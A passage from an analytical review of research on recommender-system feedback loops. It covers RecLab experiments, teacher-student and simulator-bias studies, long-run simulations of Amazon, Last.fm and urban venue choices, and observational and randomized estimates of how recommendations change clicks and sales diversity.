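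The popularity recommender had almost the same nDCG as Random and, where tastes were fixed, earned about the same ratings. In topics-dynamic it did much better, because it kept showing everyone the same topics and their liking for those topics grew. By the end of a run, users' average liking for two topics had risen from about 3 to above 4.5. The offline test used ratings from before this change, so it couldn't have predicted it. Changing tastes instead slowed the improvement of CF-NADE, another neural network.

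### Starting with one rating per user

The order of the models can change when there is little initial data. Krauth and colleagues repeated the topics-static experiment with only 1,000 random ratings, one per user on average, and two kinds of matrix factorization that had been among the best models with 100,000 ratings. One was a Bayesian version that adjusts its own settings as it learns, and the other was a simpler version whose settings came from the earlier experiment. The Bayesian version improved faster at first but ended up below the simpler one.

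They also tested two forms of exploration. In one, the system picked an item at random 10% or 20% of the time. In the other, it picked every item at random, with probability proportional to the item's predicted rating raised to the power of 20 or 8. With a power of 20, an item with a predicted rating of 5 is about 87 times as likely to be picked as one with a predicted rating of 4, and with a power of 8, it is about six times as likely.

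Every form of exploration made the models' predictions more accurate over all pairs of users and items, and more randomness increased accuracy further. But users didn't always get better recommendations. Choosing recommendations by random draws raised the ratings that the Bayesian version earned, while the simpler version did worse the more it explored.

A real platform can't measure accuracy over all pairs, because it sees ratings only for what it recommends. By that measure, exploration made the simpler version look less accurate, although its knowledge of the whole catalogue had improved. (Krauth and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences could be chance.)

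### The random sample at the start

Krauth and colleagues sampled the offline ratings uniformly to isolate what happens after deployment, since data from an earlier recommender would have added a second source of error. The live phase contains a feedback loop because every model retrains on responses to its own recommendations. They therefore tested whether a score on uniformly sampled data still predicts performance once feedback begins, and found that it mostly does.

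A researcher working from an ordinary log has data that was already distorted before the test started. RecLab's main experiments don't cover that case.

Krauth's thesis adds an experiment with biased samples, again in topics-static. In one log, a rating's chance of being included depended on its value and on how active the user was, with both patterns copied from MovieLens. With the published settings, an item that a user would rate 4 was about three times as likely to enter the log as one they would rate 2. Another log favoured low ratings instead.

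The models ranked in much the same order on both logs as on a random sample. The log that favoured high ratings inflated nDCG, but models trained on it were no better than the others when tested on random ratings, so the inflation came from the test data. Krauth concludes that sampling bias in popular datasets is probably not a concern for rankings of models.

This conclusion goes too far, because the bias in these logs depends on users' ratings and activity, not on any recommender's predictions. A holdout test is thought to go wrong by rewarding models that resemble the deployed one, and here no model was deployed. A more direct test would let one of the eleven recommenders collect the log and then score all eleven on it. Chaney and colleagues did this with two models in their preprint, and the models' order was reversed on one of the two logs.

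In a later paper on breaking feedback loops (2022), Krauth and colleagues used RecLab to study how feedback affects training. They trained one copy of a matrix factorization model on responses to its own recommendations and another on ratings of randomly chosen items, then tested both on random pairs in beta-rank and in a MovieLens-based world. The copy trained on random items predicted and ranked better, though Krauth and colleagues note that it effectively saw more data.

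This is consistent with the AutoRec result, because the two experiments measure different things. A model that learns from its own recommendations may be less accurate across the whole catalogue but more accurate on the items it is likely to recommend.

The same comparison gives mixed evidence for the claim that feedback makes users more alike. In the MovieLens-based world, feedback raised the average Jaccard index of users' recommendations. But in beta-rank, Chaney and colleagues' own world, the copy that learned from random items gave users more similar recommendations than the copy with feedback. Krauth and colleagues conclude that a model's built-in tendencies and the amount of data can matter more than the feedback loop.

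### A student that learns from its own recommendations

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated a recommender system with a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher is a fixed table with the probability that each of 4,000 simulated users will accept each of 200 items. The student is a matrix factorization model trained to estimate these probabilities from the users' answers. It starts with only 800 random answers, one for every five users. At each step, the system recommends one item to every user, records who accepts, and retrains the student. It never recommends the same item to a user twice, so after 200 steps every user has been offered all 200 items.

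Part of the acceptance probability has nothing to do with taste. It is

β + (1 − β) × taste

where β is the chance of accepting an item regardless of what it is. If taste alone would give an item a 25% chance and β is 0.4, the user accepts it with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. A higher β therefore makes the answers less informative.

The student's errors shrank over time under every strategy, so feedback didn't make it steadily worse. But they shrank slowly when the student always recommended its top pick. When it picked a random item 10% of the time, the error fell to a small fraction of that level, almost as low as with entirely random recommendations. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because each strategy's error covers only the user-item pairs it collected, and some answers are inherently harder to predict than others. For example, a user who accepts an item half the time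 is less predictable than one who nearly always refuses it.

Comparisons with the teacher's table avoid this problem. Burghardt and Lerman measured the correlation between items' popularity after 100 steps and the popularity they would have had if everyone had been offered every item. They also measured the correlation in item popularity between separate runs. Without exploration, both correlations fell as β rose, so an item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. When 10% of recommendations were random, both correlations were much higher.

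A simplified student with only one number per user and per item shows how this can happen. It ranks the items in the same order for everyone, and that order depends on a few accidental early answers. The full student uses five numbers, so it can personalize, but it still recommended some items far more often than it should have. The Gini coefficient of item popularity was often higher without exploration than with any other strategy. A high value alone isn't a sign of error, because an ideal recommender also starts with a high Gini coefficient when it offers the best items first.

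Users also accepted more items overall with some exploration than with none or with entirely random recommendations. This gain became very small, though still statistically significant, when β varied at random between pairs and tastes were harder to learn.

Exploration does unusually little harm in this simulation, however. Every user eventually sees all 200 items, so a poor random pick only brings forward something they would have been offered later. On a platform with millions of items, a poor pick takes the place of something better. That may be one reason exploration looks better here than in RecLab, where it helped one model and hurt another. Burghardt and Lerman also didn't compare several models by holdout evaluation, so their results show how a loop affects training, but not whether an offline test on data from the loop would choose the right model.

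### The case for testing in simulators

Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) argue in the position paper *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* that simulation should replace much of offline testing. The researchers, most of them at the advertising company Criteo, say that scores such as nDCG correlate poorly with live results. These scores measure how well a model predicts what people did next, whereas a company wants to know how people will respond to a recommendation. They report that staff at many companies check a model's recommendations by hand before allowing a live test.

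They also doubt that inverse propensity scoring can fix this, and give an example with about a million advertisements. The log holds a million showings to one type of visitor. The old system showed its top-ranked advertisement 99% of the time and otherwise picked at random, so about 10,000 showings are spread over a million alternatives. If 1% of those showings lead to a click, about 100 advertisements will each have one click from a single showing.

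If an advertisement is shown with a propensity of one in 100 million and gets a click, that click is counted 100 million times. Divided by a million logged showings, this gives an estimate of 100 clicks per showing, when the true rate is 0.01. A team can cap the weights to keep the estimate within the possible range, but then the choice of cap determines whether the advertisement looks better than the current favourite.

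A simulator avoids both problems because it can produce a response to any recommendation. Aouali and colleagues describe two uses. A team can run a learning method many times in an invented world to check that it learns anything sensible, then train it on real logs. Or it can fit a simulator to past behaviour, find the recommender that does best in it, and deploy that one directly. They say the second use is probably too idealistic, since a good simulator may need to be as complex as the recommender itself. They call the success of the whole approach speculative, and suggest comparing simulations with offline scores by how well each predicts the winners of live trials.

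Krauth and colleagues argue that failure in a simple simulated world is strong evidence that a recommender won't work on real people, though success there doesn't show that it will. This seems right for general-purpose methods, unless they fail because of something artificial in the simulation. Winecoff and colleagues complain that simulation studies differ widely in approach and often describe their methods poorly, which makes simulators hard to compare.

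### What a simulator inherits from its data

A simulator has to model how users would respond to items they never saw. If it learns this from closed-loop data, its simulated ground truth will include the algorithmic confounding in that data.

For RecLab's ML-100K world, for example, Krauth and colleagues fitted a matrix factorization model to 100,000 MovieLens ratings and treated its predicted ratings as the simulated users' true tastes. But MovieLens's own recommendations had influenced the ratings used to fit the model. Those ratings also cover only about 6% of the user-film pairs, and the rest are the model's estimates. RecLab then draws pairs uniformly from the completed table, which gives a random sample of the simulated users' tastes but not open-loop data about real people. If the fitted model underrates a film that MovieLens seldom recommended, the offline and live results will still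 agree because both rely on the same wrong value.

The simulated world may also favour some recommenders, because its ground truth comes from LibFM, a software library for factorization models, and two of the eleven recommenders are LibFM models. The agreement between offline and live results in ML-100K shows that the finding isn't limited to completely invented numbers, but it adds little evidence about how MovieLens users would respond.

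Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, measured how much it matters when a simulator inherits bias from its data. They built two simulators from the ordinary ratings in Yahoo! Music and Coat, one using plain matrix factorization and the other weighting each rating by its inverse propensity. Simulated users clicked on anything they would rate above 3. Huang and colleagues trained a recommender in each simulator by trial and error to get as many clicks as possible from ten recommendations. They then ran both recommenders in a third simulator, built from the datasets' ratings of randomly chosen items.

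On Yahoo!, five-star ratings make up 24.6% of the ordinary ratings but only 2.6% of the random ones, so the plain simulator's users responded positively far too often. In the random cases, the plain simulator correctly predicted whether a listener would click 76% of the time, compared with 89% for the corrected simulator. On Coat, both were right about 83% of the time. The recommender trained in the plain simulator collected more clicks during training than the one trained in the corrected simulator, but it mostly collected fewer when both were run in the simulator built from random ratings.

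The exception was a Yahoo! test that allowed only randomly selected songs that the listener had rated, where the recommenders hardly differed. The test could hardly have shown a difference, because each listener had ten such songs and received ten recommendations, so any recommender that avoided repeats would end up playing all ten. The other Yahoo! tests used a model to fill in missing ratings, so the reference ratings were partly estimated. The experiment also measures all kinds of selection together, including the listeners' own, and does not isolate the radio service's share.

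Synthetic data at least lets researchers vary the bias while keeping everything else fixed, as the survey *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022) also points out. Huang and colleagues did this with 300 users and 300 items. Correcting the simulator produced a better recommender when high ratings were strongly overrepresented, but a worse one over ten recommendations when the bias was weak, probably because the correction weights added noise. A team would therefore have to know how biased its log is before deciding whether to correct its simulator, and the most direct way to find out is to show some items at random.

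## Long-run simulations built on real purchases, music listening and city visits

Two simulations from 2026 start from records of what real people bought, played or ate, then model two or three years of the same people's choices under the influence of recommenders. Those later choices follow invented rules. In the first simulation, following recommendations made Amazon shoppers much more alike but Last.fm listeners barely more alike. In the second, recommenders that retrained every week left at least a fifth of a city's food venues without visits from the simulated residents, but only one of the four main algorithms clearly increased segregation by income. Whether such results count as homogenization depends on the baseline, and the first team reversed its conclusion about individual diversity after switching baselines.

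### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchase histories volunteered by Amazon customers and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. They kept people who were active in at least three months of each year, which left 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners. The items are coarse, since each Last.fm item is one of 9,254 artists. Each Amazon item is apparently one of 1,448 product categories, such as coffee or electrical outlets, so two shoppers count as alike if both bought coffee, whatever the brand.

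The first six months of data are used to train and tune the recommenders. The simulation then runs for 24 months. Each day, people make as many choices as they really made that day, and the simulation decides only what they choose. For each choice, a person picks from the recommender's top 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses unaided. Items with higher scores in the top 20 are more likely to be picked. Barlacchi and colleagues tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight recommenders. Each recommender retrains every month on records that include the choices its own earlier recommendations produced.

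At an adoption rate of zero nobody follows the recommender, so this setting is the study's picture of a world without one. Everything the study finds about recommendations is relative to it, which makes the rule for unaided choice important. Each person picks from a shortlist. Four tenths of the shortlist are the month's most popular items, four tenths are the person's own most frequent past choices, and two tenths are random items the person has never tried. The chance of picking an item from the shortlist is proportional to exp(V/τ), where

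V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here s is the number of times anyone has consumed the item, and G is the Gini coefficient of the person's past choices over the items they have tried. The λ term gives rare items a small boost. The parameter τ controls how strictly the person sticks to the items with the highest V, and it comes from how quickly they took up new items in the real data. The term c is the same for every item, so it does not affect the choice.

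Without the rarity boost and the noise, an item's chance is proportional to (1 + s)^(G/τ). If τ is 1, a shopper with a Gini of 0.4 is 2.5 times as likely to pick an item with 999 past purchases as one with 99, and a shopper with a Gini of 0.7 is five times as likely. People with uneven habits therefore favour bestsellers more, which probably makes their habits more uneven still. The bestsellers then take places on the next month's shortlists, so the baseline has a rich-get-richer loop even without a recommender.

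### Shoppers converged and listeners hardly did

In the Amazon simulations, most recommenders concentrated purchases on fewer categories. The effect was strongest for SpectralCF, a neural model that uses the network of links between users and items. After two years, the Gini coefficient of purchases over all categories was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

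Shoppers also became more alike. The average Jaccard index more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption under the recommenders SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2, a network that also uses attributes such as age and product category.

These three models already recommended only a small part of the catalogue before the loop began. In the initial accuracy tests, SpectralCF covered only 1.7% of it (about 25 categories), DCN-V2 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. If a model recommends the same 25 categories to everybody, people who follow it will end up alike even if it never retrains. Barlacchi and colleagues did not run a version that trained only once, so we can't tell from their results how much of the convergence comes from feedback and how much from narrow lists at the start.

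The effects were much weaker on Last.fm, where the collective Gini changed little with adoption and user similarity rose by at most about 15%. ItemKNN, a neighbourhood method that recommends items similar to those a person already consumes, even made listeners slightly less alike. The most popular artists gained plays, but almost entirely from people who already listened to them. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weak effect to sparser data, since 366 listeners spread over 9,254 artists have little in common. The results are again consistent with the models' differences in coverage. DCN-V2 had the lowest coverage on Last.fm and produced the largest rise in similarity, while SpectralCF covered 57% of the artists and left the distribution of listeners almost unchanged.

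(The Last.fm similarity results aren't entirely consistent. The comparison at the end of the run has similarity rising with adoption under most models, but the account of the monthly averages has it lower at higher adoption rates. Both differences are small.)

An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), used only the Amazon data, with 2,191 shoppers and a partly different set of models. Full adoption raised similarity by 110% under LightGCN, a neural model that spreads information along the links between users and items, and lowered it by up to 33% under NeuMF, another neural model. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 bestselling categories. NeuMF was the most accurate model in the test, so on these data a platform didn't have to make its customers more alike to predict their purchases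 well.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose four listeners each play only one artist, all different, and a recommender then switches everyone to the same two popular artists. Each listener now plays two artists instead of one, but the group as a whole plays two instead of four.

In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) simulated visits to venues in New York and Tokyo. They found that recommendations made each person's visits more varied but concentrated total visits on popular places. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues reported the same pattern for most of their models on Amazon purchases. From no adoption to full adoption, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% (LightGCN) to 35% (NeuMF), meaning people spread their purchases more evenly. This change came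 from medium and heavy buyers. The lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed, probably because the models had too few of their purchases to learn from.

The 2026 paper makes the same comparison and finds that the individual Gini fell sharply on Last.fm under all eight recommenders. On Amazon it changed only mildly, and under some models it rose slightly at intermediate adoption rates. But Barlacchi and colleagues now call the apparent gains in individual diversity "illusory", because the individual Gini rises month after month within any single run. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume, however varied their consumption was at first.

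### Whether the gain is illusory

Barlacchi and colleagues plot the monthly averages as one curve per adoption rate. They report that the individual Gini rises "for all adoption rates", including zero, where no one takes a recommendation, so recommendations can't be what makes consumption less even. The curves also start at different levels but rise in much the same way, whereas they should rise faster at higher adoption rates if following recommendations caused the decline in diversity.

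The rule for unaided choice draws 40% of the shortlist from a person's own favourites and pulls people with uneven habits towards bestsellers. This probably explains some of the decline at low adoption rates, but it can't explain the decline at full adoption, where nobody makes an unaided choice.

A likelier common cause is how the individual Gini is calculated. It covers a person's whole consumption history, which keeps growing, and includes only items they have consumed at least once. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every month along with one item they have never bought before. After one month both counts are 1 and the Gini is 0. It rises to 0.17 after two months, 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two years, although the shopper's habits haven't changed and they have tried 24 new items. Any regular favourite will produce a similar rise as the counts build up, fast at first and then levelling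 off, as in the Last.fm curves. The simulated people start with some months of history, which would weaken the effect but not remove it.

A Gini that rises over time is poor evidence that anything narrows people's consumption. The number of different items in a person's history can't fall as the history grows, and a rising Gini shows only that repeat purchases are accumulating faster for some items than for others.

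The comparison across adoption rates is much better evidence about the effect of recommendations, because the same people make the same number of choices on the same days and differ only in how often they follow the recommender. In the Last.fm simulation, listeners who followed recommendations still had clearly more even consumption than unaided listeners when the simulation ended after 24 months.

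The simulated gain in evenness doesn't show that people explore more. Barlacchi and colleagues note that under SpectralCF, Last.fm users mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. The gain also depends on how much people would explore without a recommender, which the simulation assumes. Mauro and colleagues' rule for unaided choices also favours finding a gain. In their model, a person tries a new venue with probability ρ × S^(−γ), where S is the number of places they have already visited. If ρ were 0.6 and γ 0.2, that probability would fall from 38% after ten places to 24% after a hundred. Compared with this declining baseline, almost any recommender that suggests unfamiliar places will appear to increase exploration.

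Real people may behave like this. In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, users without recommendations chose items increasingly similar to their previous ones, because enjoying an item taught them that they would probably enjoy similar items. The effect was stronger among users who disliked risk, who sometimes chose items similar to one they had not enjoyed because they knew what to expect. Recommendations weakened the narrowing by telling users about less similar items. But this simulation also relies on an invented rule, so its result makes the baseline more plausible without confirming it.

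### Choosing where four cities eat

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates visits to food venues in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. Unlike songs, restaurants have limited seating and bring their customers into the same room, and the simulation accounts for both differences. It starts from phone location records covering October 2016 to March 2017 and includes 4,000 simulated residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from four income groups. The groups are based on the income of residents' home neighbourhoods because the records contain no personal incomes.

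Residents keep the dates and lengths of all their real trips, and the simulation changes only which venue they go to for food. For each food trip, the recommender lists up to 20 venues within a realistic distance that still have room that week. A venue has room until it reaches 1.5 times the number of visits residents actually made to it in the matching week. In the main setting, residents always follow the recommendations and are more likely to pick venues with higher scores. The recommender retrains every week on the last four months of visits. The six-month schedules repeat to fill three years. The other people in the location data, about 66,000 to 291,000 per area, keep their real movements and count among the people residents meet.

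Weng and colleagues measure how unevenly a person's time among others is spread over the four income groups:

S = (2/3) × Σ |share of time with the group − 1/4|

S is 0 if a person spends equal time around all four groups, and 1 if they spend all their time around only one. Time shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an S of 0.27, close to the observed average of 0.29 in Boston.

For venues, they took all those that residents visited in the first four months of data and measured the share that no simulated resident had visited in the previous three months. They also ran a version of each algorithm that was trained only once, a control that the Amazon and Last.fm study lacks. The table gives the Boston results.

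| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | nDCG on past visits | Income segregation (observed: 0.291) | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| ItemKNN | Similarity to places the resident has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| UserKNN | Visits by the most similar residents | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
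| Markov | Where everyone goes next from the same area and type of food | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| LightGCN | Network of residents and venues | 0.180 | 0.224 | 17.8% | Not reported |
| Random choice | Nothing | Not reported | 0.163 | 3.0% | Not reported |

### Venues that drop out of the data

Across the four areas, the four main algorithms left 21% to 71% of venues unvisited with weekly retraining, and 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited share. In Boston, for example, UR-POI left 45.8% of venues unvisited with retraining, and retraining added 30.7 of those percentage points, or 67%.

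A venue that receives no visits for four months disappears from the training data, so the retrained model can't recommend it. When residents go only where the recommender sends them, the loss is permanent. A model trained only once still includes the venue and may recommend it the next month. The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. The odds that a venue went unvisited were 48% lower for each standard deviation increase in neighbourhood visits. Losses were also somewhat higher in lower-income neighbourhoods.

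This is strong evidence that retraining a model can cause damage that its first version doesn't. The size of the damage is less certain. A venue that no simulated resident visits can stay open, because the simulated residents are a small part of the population and everyone else keeps eating where they did before. Assuming full adoption also exaggerates the loss. In Boston, lower adoption rates left fewer venues unvisited under every algorithm.

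Weng and colleagues also don't report how many venues the same residents actually left unvisited in an average three months. A venue visited once in the first four months could easily get no visits in the next three even if no one used a recommender. Random choice left only 3% unvisited, but it spreads visits more evenly than real people do (a Gini of 0.575 against 0.629), so the 3% can't be used as the baseline. If the natural level were 10%, the recommender under UR-POI would be responsible for about 36 points instead of 46, and retraining's share of that would rise from 67% to 86%. Omitting the baseline therefore overstates the total loss due to the recommender and understates retraining's share of it.

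At least a fifth of venues lost their visits under each of the four main algorithms, but LightGCN left 17.8% unvisited. LightGCN had been the most homogenizing model in the 2025 Amazon simulation. Distance and capacity may explain the difference, since they limit how many people in Boston can go to the same 20 restaurants but don't stop shoppers across a country from buying in the same 20 categories.

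### What a test on past visits leaves out

UR-POI was the most accurate of the four main algorithms in every area. In simulations using it, residents were 15% to 21% more segregated by income than in their real visits. In Boston, the lowest income group was already the most segregated, and its segregation rose from 0.360 to 0.413. Retraining accounted for about three quarters of the overall increase, probably because UR-POI recommends only places the resident has visited. With retraining, a favourite that a resident hasn't visited for four months drops off their list, and no new place replaces it.

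A holdout test can't reveal these effects. It scores the algorithms on real visits from the last two months of data, which their recommendations didn't influence, so it can't show venues losing customers or people dining with different company. It also trains each algorithm only once, which leaves out the weekly retraining that causes most of the harm. Worse, people often return to familiar places, so the algorithm that recommends those places gets the best score.

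The four algorithms ranked in the same order for accuracy and segregation in all four areas. In Boston the segregation ranking also held at lower adoption rates, at other venue capacities, and for parks and other outdoor venues. This doesn't show that accuracy itself causes segregation, because the algorithms differ mainly in how much they rely on a resident's own history, which raises both accuracy and segregation. LightGCN was much less accurate than UserKNN but produced the same segregation. UR-POI is also closer to a model of habit than to a product, since few people need an app to suggest places they already go.

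UserKNN and Markov sent people from all income groups to the same places, which made residents less segregated than in the observed data. The overlap between residents' visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times the observed level, which is severe homogenization by the usual measure. UR-POI kept people in their separate routines and segregated them more. Ranking the algorithms by overlap alone would give nearly the opposite order from ranking them by segregation. Neither measure would show that ItemKNN left the fewest venues empty of the four algorithms.

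### Promoting the less visited places

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. It rescores every venue within reach as

(1 − λ) × the algorithm's score + λ × a bonus for having few visitors

where both parts run from 0 to 1. The bonus is a rescaled version of 1/log(2 + n), and n is the number of residents who visited in the last four months. Suppose the most popular venue in reach has a score of 1 and no bonus, while a quiet one has a score of 0.4 and the full bonus. With λ at 0.3, the popular venue leads by 0.70 to 0.58. With λ at 0.45, the quiet one leads by 0.67 to 0.55.

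The Boston results use, for each algorithm, the strongest setting of the remedy that lowered its nDCG by no more than 15%. The share of venues left unvisited fell by between 54% and 75%, and under UserKNN it went from about 62% to about 15%. Segregation fell by 14% under ItemKNN, 7% under UR-POI and 4% under UserKNN, but rose by 1% under Markov. Even with the remedy, UR-POI left people 13% more segregated than they really were. These figures come from a single run per algorithm.

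The venues most likely to drop out of the data get a few visits, which keep them in the next round of training. A more personalized remedy had almost no effect. It matched the share of less popular venues on each resident's list to their share of that resident's past visits. Less popular venues make up little of anyone's history, so the lists contained few of them.

An evaluator relying only on a holdout test would reject the successful remedy, because the test measures the lost accuracy but none of the benefits. They would also reject switching from UR-POI to ItemKNN, which lowers nDCG by only 4% to 5% and improves both other outcomes in every area.

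However, the simulation doesn't measure whether residents enjoy their meals. They visit the places recommended to them, so a quiet restaurant gains visits even if it is quiet because the food is bad. Weng and colleagues checked whether the remedy sent people to places where their own income group was a small minority, which people tend to avoid, and found that it mostly didn't. The share of a person's venues where their own group made up at least half of the visitors fell by 8% under ItemKNN and rose under the other three algorithms.

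### More alike than what?

In *To Recommend or Not?*, Chang and Ugander (2021) argue that claims about filter bubbles need a counterfactual, and they model worlds with and without a recommender. Users' tastes and films are points on a line, and everyone wants the film nearest to their taste. Without a recommender, users know their own taste but get only a noisy impression of each film, perhaps from its trailer. The recommender has exact information about the films but only a noisy estimate of each user's taste.

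Their model can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recommender. Suppose there are very many films, and that tastes, films and the errors in users' impressions each have a variance of 1. A user with taste x then chooses, on average, a film at x/2. The films that seem to suit an unusual taste are often ordinary ones with misleading trailers, because there are more ordinary films. Across all users, the chosen films have a variance of 0.75.

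The recommender in this example estimates users' tastes with an error variance of 0.25, then pulls those estimates towards the average user, a standard technique called shrinkage that reduces the average error. The films it picks have a variance of 0.8. An ideal recommender would match everyone's taste exactly, giving a variance of 1. Choices made with the real recommender are therefore more alike than with the ideal one, but more diverse than with none.

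Whether the recommender homogenizes choices also depends on how people would choose without it. If users allowed for misleading trailers by shrinking their own impressions in the same way, their unaided choices would have a variance of 1.5, and the recommender would homogenize by either standard.

Aridor and colleagues' simulation, which includes both baselines, gives a similar result. Each user's successive choices were more varied with recommendations than without, but less varied than under an ideal recommender that knew every user's tastes. Chaney and colleagues compared only with an ideal recommender, so the excess overlap they found doesn't show that users would have been less alike with no recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues compared only with no recommender, so their study doesn't show how much good recommendations would have contributed to the doubling of similarity on Amazon anyway.

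The starting data are a third baseline, and the least reliable, because comparing a run with its own beginning mixes the recommender's effect with everything else that changes over time, including the growth of people's histories. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, at an adoption rate of 0.8, NeuMF made people less alike than unaided shoppers were at the end of the run, probably because the unaided shoppers drew on the bestsellers and converged by themselves. Compared with the starting data, NeuMF appeared to have no effect, since similarity stayed flat for two years. The same mixing of effects is why an increase in individual diversity came to seem illusory.

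Real histories make these simulations more realistic, but they also come from a world that already had recommenders, so they can't provide a baseline without them. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that recommendations lead to 35% of Amazon's page views, so Amazon's own system had probably influenced the purchases on which Barlacchi and colleagues trained their models and their unaided shoppers. Weng and colleagues treat the observed visits as the level without any recommender, although residents in 2016 already had map and review apps on their phones.

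## What people choose when recommendations are withheld or disturbed

The simulations relied on assumptions about how people choose without a recommender. A platform can observe this by hiding recommendations from some users or changing what they see, and outsiders can occasionally learn something similar from an unexpected surge in traffic. On Amazon, such surges suggest that about three quarters of clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway. Randomized trials at a retailer, Spotify and Netflix show that recommendations still change what people choose. Whether they concentrate demand on popular items seems to depend largely on what the control group saw instead.

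### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended winter hat. Simply counting clicks would attribute that visit to the recommender, but a person shopping for winter clothes might well have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call this a convenience click, because the recommendation only saved the shopper some effort. A causal click is recorded in the same way, but it takes the shopper to a page they would not otherwise have visited.

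To separate clicks caused by recommendations from clicks that would have happened anyway, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when visits to one product's page surged but visits to its recommended products through search or browsing did not increase. The additional visitors then seem to have no separate interest in the recommended products, so any extra clicks on those recommendations count as causal. A surge that follows an author's television appearance may not qualify, because viewers may look for all of the author's books.

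The data came from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. They made 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014, and a code in each web address showed whether the visitor had arrived through a recommendation. A surge had to bring at least ten people and five times the product's usual traffic. Direct visits to each recommended product had to stay flat, defined fairly loosely as varying by at most 30% of the size of the surge. These criteria left 4,314 surges.

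Suppose a product page normally gets 1,000 visits a week and 120 clicks on its recommendations. One day a surge brings 1,000 extra visitors, who make 30 extra clicks. Their click rate of 3% is the estimate of the causal rate. Applied to the 1,000 ordinary visits, it gives 30 causal clicks, so the other 90 of the 120, or 75%, would have happened anyway. (The 3% and the 75% are the actual estimates, and the other numbers are made up to fit them.)

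About 30% of product-page visits in the data came through recommendations, so a naive count of the recommender's effect is 30 of every 100 visits. If the recommender caused only a quarter of those 30, it added 7.5 visits, the site would have had 92.5 without it, and the naive count is four times too high. Sharma and colleagues note that a randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping site found a similar effect, with recommendations raising page views per user by 5% to 9%.

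Sharma and colleagues regard their estimate that a quarter of recommendation clicks are causal as an upper limit. The calculation assumes that every ordinary visitor was open to a causal click, and people would probably search more if Amazon removed all its recommendations. But it also assumes that ordinary visitors respond to recommendations as rarely as the newcomers do. If the newcomers came for one product and left, their low click rate is a poor guide to how people who were browsing would respond. The researchers found no sign that discounts or the holiday season explained the result, and the newcomers were, if anything, more interested in the product's category than usual visitors. That is reassuring, but people interested in a category may still not be in the mood to browse it.

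The flat-traffic test also has a weakness. It assumes that demand for a product will show up in direct visits as well as in clicks on recommendations, as a follow-up by the same team, *Split-door criterion* (2016), states explicitly. This is plausible, but a convenient link also gives people less reason to search. The estimate covers only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which were the same for every visitor, and e-books were overrepresented among the surges. Multiplying Yandex Music's 48.74% share of recommended listens by a quarter would therefore be unjustified, even though that percentage is a naive count of the same kind.

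### A shop with and without recommendations

The Amazon study estimates how many visits a recommender adds, but not whether it changes what people buy. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, 876,301 visitors saw no recommendations. Another 137,167 saw a panel of products that buyers of the current item had also purchased, and 124,770 saw one of products that its viewers had also viewed. Both panels used a neighbourhood method that learned from the whole site's records and updated every three days.

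Visitors shown either recommendation panel bought about 5% more items on average than visitors shown none. But fewer than 2% of visitors bought anything, so the purchase results depend on about 2,000 buyers in each of the two groups with recommendations.

Sales became more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar sorted the products into 963 narrow categories, such as speakers or desktop computers, and found a significantly higher Gini coefficient under both panels than without recommendations. With the purchase-based panel, the bestselling category accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five categories accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. A separate analysis of the shop's 16 departments found that this panel raised the Gini coefficient significantly in seven (from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys, for example) and lowered it significantly in none.

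The less popular categories lost market share without losing sales. For every 100 purchases in the control group, 2.2 were in the top category and 97.8 were in other categories. The same number of visitors who saw the purchase-based panel made 105 purchases, with 5.9 in the top category and 99.1 in the others. Lee and Hosanagar likewise found that even the least popular categories sold more. A small producer may therefore be better off with the recommender, unless its business depends on market share.

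The variety of each person's purchases did not change consistently, but the measure could hardly have detected a change. Most buyers bought a single item, and Lee and Hosanagar calculated each person's Gini coefficient over all categories, including the hundreds from which that person bought nothing. With 963 categories, someone who buys from one category scores 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.9979.

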